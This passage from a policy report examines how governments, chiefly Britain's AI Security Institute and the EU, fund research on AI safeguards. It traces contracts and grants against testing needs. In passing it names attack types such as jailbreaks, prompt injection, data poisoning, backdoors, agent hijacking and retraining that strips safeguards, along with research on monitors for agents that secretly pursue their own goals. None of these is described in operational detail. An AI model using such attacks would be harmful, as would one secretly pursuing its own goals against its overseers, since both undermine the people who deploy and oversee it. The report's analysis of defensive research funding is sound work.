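The order of the tasks suggests that the tender was designed with such disputes in mind. Contractors first hold workshops with the AI Office to decide how a harm could happen and how much risk is too much. They then build tests for those scenarios, write a standard procedure for running them and produce a template for reporting the results. Test results can therefore be compared with a limit the office set beforehand, rather than one chosen after the results were known.

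Suppose the office decides that a model's safeguards should delay a novice seeking help with a biological weapon by at least 30 days. The contractors would have to define a novice, choose the requests, and agree on how to count failed attempts. They could then test every company's models the same way. A university with a grant might change its method halfway through because it had found a more interesting attack, which is often good research but makes the results harder to use against a developer.

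The Commission also wants new tests that it keeps private, so that developers cannot train their models to pass them. US CAISI's agent-hijacking experiment showed that testing with familiar attacks can give very misleading results.

However, private tests are harder for outsiders to check. A developer could reasonably ask to see a test that its model had failed, but the Commission could not safely reuse the questions after sharing them. An independent expert could instead inspect the full test and report on whether it was fair. The Commission could also publish the method with harmless example questions so that other researchers could look for mistakes.

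The Commission can ask contractors for red teaming and studies of how much a model helps an attacker, but only when it needs them. The amount of the tender that will pay for attack research therefore cannot be known in advance. A sensible upper limit is €5 million, the combined value of Lots 1, 2 and 4, which deal most directly with misuse. Most of that could go to measuring what models can do. The contractors will brief the Commission on new ways to reduce risk, but the notice does not require them to build defences.

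### European research grants

EU funding for universities and companies to build defences comes from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. In a 2026 call known as SecureAI, *Enhancing the Security, Privacy and Robustness of AI Models and Systems*, the European Commission asks for systems that resist deliberate manipulation, defences against new kinds of attack, and ways to detect poisoned data and backdoors (hidden weaknesses that an attacker can trigger later).

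This call is the clearest match to safeguards research among the European programmes, although it is broader than language models. For example, it mentions misclassification, which is more of a concern for image recognition systems than for chatbots. It also covers privacy methods that let governments and companies run AI on their confidential data, but a proposal on those methods alone would not count. We found no confirmed budget or list of winners.

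The European Commission sought new methods of evaluating general-purpose models in an earlier Horizon call, now closed. It wanted results that the AI Office could use for enforcement and developers could use to check themselves. The call covered both capabilities and risks, so only projects that test models against an attacker would count as research on safeguard robustness. Its budget was not found either.

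The two kinds of funding could work well together. For example, if a contractor finds that agents from every developer obey instructions hidden in documents, the Commission could ask for defences in its next research call. It could describe the weakness in general terms to avoid revealing the private test.

### Singapore, Japan, South Korea and Australia

Singapore's institute is based at Nanyang Technological University's Digital Trust Centre, so university researchers do much of its work. Singapore also ran a public red-teaming exercise in late 2024, in which participants looked for cultural stereotypes in models' answers. This is useful in a region with many languages, but it did not test safeguards against misuse such as crime.

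Japan's institute mainly coordinates the work of ministries and writes guidance. In September 2024 it issued a guide to red teaming, which can help companies plan tests. South Korea placed its institute inside a state-funded research laboratory, where staff do research themselves. Neither arrangement provides funding for safeguards research unless the institute also pays outside researchers.

Australia announced its institute in November 2025, two years after Britain. It has contributed to the Alignment Project. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* also lists an agreement between Australia and Canada to cooperate on AI safety. Such an agreement may lead to shared tests or joint grants, but it is not itself funding.

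We found no grant or contract with a confirmed amount for attack or safeguards research involving any of the four institutes. Other agencies in these countries may fund such work, as DARPA does in the United States and CSE in Canada. A proper search would have to cover national science funders and defence ministries, in Japanese and Korean as well as English.

### The International Network and synthetic content

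The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, according to the Government of Canada's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. One of its first subjects was synthetic content, meaning text, pictures, sound and video made by AI. At the time, governments and foundations announced more than US$11 million for research on synthetic content, with Australia and South Korea among the contributors.

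Little of that money is likely to count as safeguards funding. Software that detects fake voice recordings can protect people from being fooled, but it doesn't make the voice generator harder to misuse. Research would count if it stopped the generator from copying a real person's voice without permission, or tested how easily an attacker could get around such a block.

The network produced a research agenda on the risks of synthetic content, which the Canadian institute's website links to. An agenda can help funders avoid paying for the same work twice. No public account was found matching the announced money to projects and results, so it is unclear how much reached researchers.

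### The programmes compared

The amounts below are limits based on published descriptions of the work, except CIFAR's, which comes from individual grants. "None found" does not mean a government spent nothing.

| Country | Funding body | Instrument | Stated threat | Amount identifiable for safeguards | Are awards public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | CIFAR, for the Canadian AI Safety Institute | Research grants | Disinformation, cyber-attacks, unreliable models and loss of control | C$200,000 to C$300,000 | Yes, with researchers and descriptions |
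| Canada | CSE and NSERC | Four-year research grant | Mainly unreliable data and untrusted models | Up to C$5.6 million | Yes, with the amount |
| Canada | National Research Council | Projects chosen by government | Cyber security and national security | None found | None found |
| European Union | AI Office | Contracts in six lots | Five groups of risks, with detailed threat models to follow | Up to €5 million | Partly, through winners' announcements |
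| European Union | Horizon Europe | Research grants | Manipulation, poisoned data and backdoors | None found | None found |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre | University research and public testing | None found for misuse | None found | None found |
| Japan | Japanese AI Safety Institute | Coordination and guidance | None found | None found | None found |
| South Korea | Korean AI Safety Institute | In-house research | Synthetic content, through the International Network | None found | None found |
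| Australia | Australian AI Safety Institute | Contribution to the Alignment Project | AI systems that act against people's intentions | None found | Projects are public, but not Australia's share |

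## Checking whether the money followed the testing needs

Anyone can compare the dates of AISI's spending on safeguards research with those of its test results. AISI published its first safeguards tests in May 2024. Of AISI's eight safeguards contracts from that year, DSIT clearly sought bids for only one, worth £298,630, after those results came out. Most of the needs that testing has revealed since then have no publicly visible matching award, though the Challenge Fund may have paid for research on some of them.

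### A method anyone can repeat

The check has four steps:

1. List the needs that testing has revealed, with the date each one first appeared in print. Define each need narrowly. Almost any award would match "better safeguards", but very few would match "the time a novice needs to get past a safeguard".
2. Assign each award to a need, going by the description of the work because titles can mislead. Some awards will fit no need, and some descriptions will be too short to tell.
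3. Record each award's value and dates, including the deadline for bids, because a funder has usually written its requirements well before then. Treat the full value of a mixed award as an upper limit.
4. Look for signs that someone used the results. A later test might use the same method, a developer might say that it adopted the defence, or a paper might carry the contract's reference number.

The money followed a need if the need appeared in a test, then in a call for bids or proposals, and then in an award. The evidence is stronger if someone also used the results of the funded work. It counts against a funder if a need repeatedly appears in tests but never in a call, or if the money goes to problems that developers are already working hard on. According to Timm and colleagues, developers have put most of their safeguards effort into biological weapons and offensive cyber security. The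 case for funding a defence in either area should therefore include what it would add to that work.

An award made before test results were published may still have been a response to them, because staff see the results months before the public does. A broad funding call will match almost any testing need, so a match is weak evidence that the call was written with that need in mind.

A government can also respond to a test without funding safeguards. AISI found in July 2026 that open models were only four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. That October the government set aside £130 million for better cyber defences in critical infrastructure and the wider economy, according to CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*. These defences should help whichever model an attacker uses, so they may be a better response to that finding than another safeguard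 on a hosted model, even though a list of safeguards awards would not include them.

### What AISI spent

At most £3.09 million from the eight 2024 contracts went to safeguards, counting the amended value of Pattern Labs' first contract. Using the "total value" field for that contract in Contracts Finder (2024) would lower that maximum to £2.99 million.

| Source of money | Lowest amount for safeguards | Highest amount for safeguards |
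|---|---|---|
| Eight contracts of 2024 | £1.17 million | £3.09 million |
| Challenge Fund | £0 | £5 million |
| Systemic Safety Grants, first phase | £0 | £0.6 million |
| Total | £1.17 million | £8.69 million |

The Challenge Fund accounts for most of the uncertainty. If AISI divided it evenly between its four subjects, safeguards received £1.25 million, and the highest total would fall to £4.94 million. The table leaves out the £2.3 million contract with Smarter Society and the £8.2 million for the Laboratory for AI Security Research because nobody has published how much of either went to safeguards. Counting both in full, along with the whole Challenge Fund, would raise the highest total to about £19 million.

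Mint's *AI oversight* puts AISI's annual budget at about £66 million. At that rate, it would have had about £132 million over 2024 and 2025, and outside safeguards research would have received between 1 and 7 per cent of that. This is a rough estimate, because AISI's 2024 budget may have been different.

AISI's own staff do much of the work on safeguards, so the small share of funding that went to outsiders does not show that AISI neglected it. The Indian Express reported that the staff had found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested. AISI does seem to have bought more research on what models can do than on safeguards. DSIT's contract with Rethink Priorities to study cyber and autonomous capabilities was worth up to £5 million, more than all eight safeguards contracts together.

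### Which needs the money reached

DSIT signed five of the eight contracts, worth £1.89 million, by 12 March 2024, two months before AISI published any safeguards results. Bidding for Gray Swan's second contract closed in about the second week of May, and bidding for Pattern Labs' second apparently closed in early June. AISI had probably written the requirements for both before the results came out.

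Faculty's threat-modelling contract, the last to check, came after AISI had stated the need for it. In May 2024, AISI said it wanted more detailed models of attackers. DSIT's *AISI Safeguard Surveys Partner* (2024) gives 16 September as the deadline for bids on work to "enrich" the safeguards team's threat models and its lists of attacks and defences. Faculty started on 11 November, within six months of AISI's statement.

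AISI may also have used the results. In March 2025, the month Faculty's contract was due to end, AISI set out its three safeguards challenges, which it organised around the attacker. A threat-modelling contract should produce that sort of thinking, but no public statement appears to link the challenges to the contract.

Blaming AISI for the early contracts would be unfair, because a new institute has to buy some research before it has results to guide it. Several of its guesses were also good. For example, Pattern Labs was working on data poisoning a year before AISI reported that poisoning might be easier than people had believed.

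The next table applies the method to the needs that testing has revealed.

| Need | When it appeared | Closest award found | Did money visibly follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More detailed models of attackers | May 2024 | Faculty, November 2024 | Yes |
| The cost of evasion for novices | May 2024, in outline | None | No |
| Test requests that represent a real threat | 2025 | Gray Swan and Pattern Labs, 2024 | No, the money came first |
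| Strong defences outside biology | Late 2025 | Pattern Labs, September 2024, on cybercrime and fraud | No, the money came first |
| Protection against prompt injection and poisoning | January and October 2025 | Pattern Labs, September 2024; possibly Oxford's systemic safety grant | Unclear, since most of the money came first |
| Open-weight safeguards that survive retraining | March 2025 | Pattern Labs, September 2024, in part | None found |
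| Resistance to automated jailbreaks | February 2026 | Faculty, January 2024, on a jailbreaking pipeline | None found yet |

The Challenge Fund could change some of these answers, because it was open from March to August 2025 and could have paid for a trial with novices, a defence against prompt injection or a safeguard that survives retraining. It closed too early to respond to the tests of late 2025 or to the automated technique AISI introduced in February 2026. AISI does not appear to have opened another call covering safeguards since, although it expects to run more academic grant programmes. It is too early to conclude that AISI has not funded work on automated jailbreaks, because DSIT has published at least one contract notice almost a year late.

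Most of the visible money went to work on hosted models. Four of the contracts, worth £2.25 million, involved jailbreaks, closed models or the misuse of agents. One of these, Pattern Labs' second contract, is the only one of the eight whose published description mentions prompt injection, poisoning or retraining, and its £459,875 had to cover all three as well as ordinary misuse. Gray Swan's £440,000 contract on agents may have included some third-party attacks. At most, then, about £900,000 from these four contracts could have gone to work on third-party attacks, and about £460,000 to work on open-weight models. The descriptions of the other four contracts, worth £838,000, are too short to show which kind of work they funded.

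This division of funding does not match the test results well. Developers were already improving their hosted models, at least for biology, while AISI's testers broke the safeguards on open-weight models very quickly. Public money would probably have done more good if spent on open-weight models, though AISI had less evidence of this in 2024 than it has now.

### Other explanations for the pattern

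The government renamed the institute in February 2025 to stress security. If ministers' priorities drove the awards, the money should then have moved towards crime and national security. All eight contracts predate the renaming, and Pattern Labs' contract already covered cybercrime, theft and fraud. The press release *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* presented the fund as reinforcing AISI's "renewed security focus" and as a way to get more businesses using AI. But two of the fund's four subjects were control and alignment, and the much larger later programme was about alignment. In DSIT's *Letter AI Security Institute*, Kyle himself argued for studying future risks as well as present ones.

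Ministers seem to have changed how the government described the work more than which outside research it funded. But some of their influence may be hard to see. The new criminal misuse team was to do its research jointly with the Home Office, according to Parallel Parliament (2025), so its costs might appear as staff salaries or in the Home Office's accounts.

A shortage of researchers is a better explanation for early 2024. DSIT received one tender for each of its technical-reasons awards, and AISI evidently thought the field had few researchers. In one of its notices, copied in Intelapp's *AI Strategic Business Partner*, AISI wrote that it wanted to "stimulate the wider safety research marketplace". By 2025 there were plenty of applicants, with more than 100 to the Challenge Fund in its first three months and more than 800 to the Alignment Project. Many may have lacked the skills to attack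 or defend a leading model, but AISI could at least choose among them.

The strongest alternative explanation is that AISI bought from companies its staff already knew. Faculty, Gray Swan and Pattern Labs won six of the eight contracts and 87 per cent of the money. Each first received a direct award and then, later in the year, won one of the three safeguards call-offs. Faculty had also worked for AISI's predecessor.

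An innocent explanation is that a company that has spent three months with AISI's researchers knows what they need and may well write the best bid. Without the number of bidders, outsiders cannot tell how competitive the later bidding was. Familiarity helps explain who got the money, but it is a weaker explanation of what they studied, because AISI could have asked the same three companies to work on open-weight models.

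Funding is also disclosed unevenly. Contracts above a certain value require a public notice, but there is almost no public record of Challenge Fund awards. This matters most for open-weight models, because research on their safeguards suits a grant better than a contract. The apparent gap in funding for that research is therefore one of the least certain results here, and a published list of awards could show that it doesn't exist.

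The list of needs may also be incomplete. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, MPs reported in 2024 that AISI had been unable to test some developers' models before release. If the weakest safeguards were on models AISI could not test, its tests would have pointed funders towards the wrong problems.

### Audits, inquiries and criticism

No audit of AISI's research funding appears to be public. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, lists a financial audit of DSIT's 2025–26 accounts on its *Science and innovation* page. A financial audit can show that a department recorded its payments properly, but it does not normally examine whether a contract for attack research dealt with the right attack.

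Parliament has paid AISI much more attention since the summer of 2026, but mostly about powers and safety rules. The Commons committee on business and science opened an inquiry in October, and AISI gave evidence on the first day. The inquiry covers safety testing, incident reporting and new legislation, according to UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

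The committee's report, *Guardrails for Growth*, lists ten weaknesses in Britain's protections. Two bear on research funding: nobody independently verifies developers' safety claims, and safeguards are insufficient for models whose release cannot be reversed. The second is consistent with AISI's own tests of open-weight models. The committee proposes a law and a new regulator, as described in the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. A regulator could stop a company from releasing such a model, but it would still need someone to work out which safeguards still work after retraining.

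Critics have raised several objections that bear on the funding:

- The Lords committee that studied language models warned of "inadvertent regulatory capture and groupthink" in DSIT and among regulators, according to IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to Reevaluate AI Safety Focus*. It also thought the debate had concentrated too much on catastrophic risks. AISI's best answer is probably its Systemic Safety Grants, for which more than 150 outside reviewers did the first sift. The safeguards contracts had no such outside review that the public can see.
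- The AI Now Institute, an American research group, saw AISI's partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory as a turn towards military and security uses of AI. It argued in AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* that the leading models carry serious security risks of their own. The government's answer was that AISI's work would not change. The visible awards support that answer, since none of the eight contracts was for a military system.
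- Liam Byrne, the chair of the business committee, complained that AISI had left a request to meet unconfirmed for almost two months. AISI then offered a date when MPs would be away, according to Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*. The institute appeared before the committee five weeks after his letter. The dispute was not about grants, but a body that takes two months to arrange a meeting may also be slow to answer questions about its spending.
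- The Commons science committee questioned a conflict of interest at ARIA, a public research agency that helps fund the Alignment Project. ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, had taken a senior role at Anthropic, which also supports the project. In House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the committee asked the AI minister what prevented ARIA from sharing commercially valuable information. AISI has said that it considers conflicts of interest throughout the Alignment Project's assessments, but that doesn't answer a question about another agency's chair.

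DSIT usually justified direct awards by citing "technical reasons" that it did not explain. AISI responded to concerns about slow grants with a shorter timetable. AISI does not appear to have explained why there is no list of Challenge Fund awards.

Grant holders could answer some of these questions. Universities with Alignment Project money have described their research, but no Challenge Fund recipient appears to have published an account of working with an AISI sponsor. A useful account would cover what the sponsor changed in the proposal, whether payments arrived on time, and whether anyone at AISI used the results.

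The AI Security Institute (AISI) probably already has much of this information. It told applicants that their research "could be applied to real world model testing" and required progress reports against financial and non-financial measures. A line in each final report stating whether AISI's testers had used the work would help answer the tracking question more than any search of contract notices.

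It may become harder to get answers about older awards. When the new government disbanded DSIT in July 2026, members of the House of Lords pressed ministers to clarify how they would fund AI and science (Saran, 2026, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*). Anyone looking for later contracts will also have to search under the names of DSIT's successors.

### How this kind of funding fails

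A grant can be too small to pay for the computing the research needs. As an invented example, suppose training one version of a safeguarded model costs £8,000, and each attempt to remove its safeguards by retraining it costs £1,000. Five versions with ten attempts each would cost £90,000, almost half the largest Challenge Fund grant, before salaries. The usual sign of this problem is a paper that tests a defence on one small model and leaves larger models for future work.

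Developers have far more computing power. In Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, OpenAI says that leading developers are uniquely placed to do research that depends on large-scale computing and advanced models. OpenAI has an interest in saying so, but it is probably right about the largest experiments. The Challenge Fund offered computing power only case by case. The Alignment Project, which gave larger grants, offered it for experiments "beyond typical academic reach", which suggests that AISI had recognised the problem. No Challenge Fund project is publicly known to have failed for lack of computing power, but this can't be checked without knowing what the projects were.

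Results can also arrive after the models or the threats have changed. Pattern Labs' 2024 contract named Llama 2, which was already more than a year old, and the American BENGAL programme started nearly two years after its deadline for proposals. Threats can change even faster. In November 2026 Andy Burnham told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. Researchers on a one-year project that began in the autumn of 2025 would have chosen their attacks before that rise.

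A reader can spot this failure by checking whether the models in a final report are still in use. A funder can make it less likely by withholding a small part of the grant, perhaps 5 per cent, until the team has repeated its main experiment on a current model. The payment should not depend on the result.

Some findings cannot be published, or only in part. Pattern Labs was to deliver its attacks to AISI, according to PublicTechnology, and some of them were presumably dangerous to release. Outsiders cannot tell a contract that produced excellent secret attacks from one that produced nothing. Computer Weekly quoted the AI minister saying that the institute worked with developers to find and fix vulnerabilities, but readers cannot tell from such a general claim whether a contractor found any of them. AISI could report how many of a contractor's attacks its red team had reproduced, and how many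 led a developer to make a change, without describing any of the attacks.

A call can also close without any public list of winners, as the Challenge Fund's apparently did. Researchers considering the next grant then cannot see what AISI has already funded, so two teams may do the same work.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, has shown that a fund of about this size can publish such a list. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names 11 recipients who shared more than $5 million, with a title for each project. One award went to the California Institute of Technology for work on detecting proteins that mimic biological threats, and another went to Apollo Research for work on monitors for AI agents that secretly pursue their own goals. A reader can start matching awards to needs from the titles alone, because they show that the first project is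 about biological threats and the second is about a model's own behaviour.
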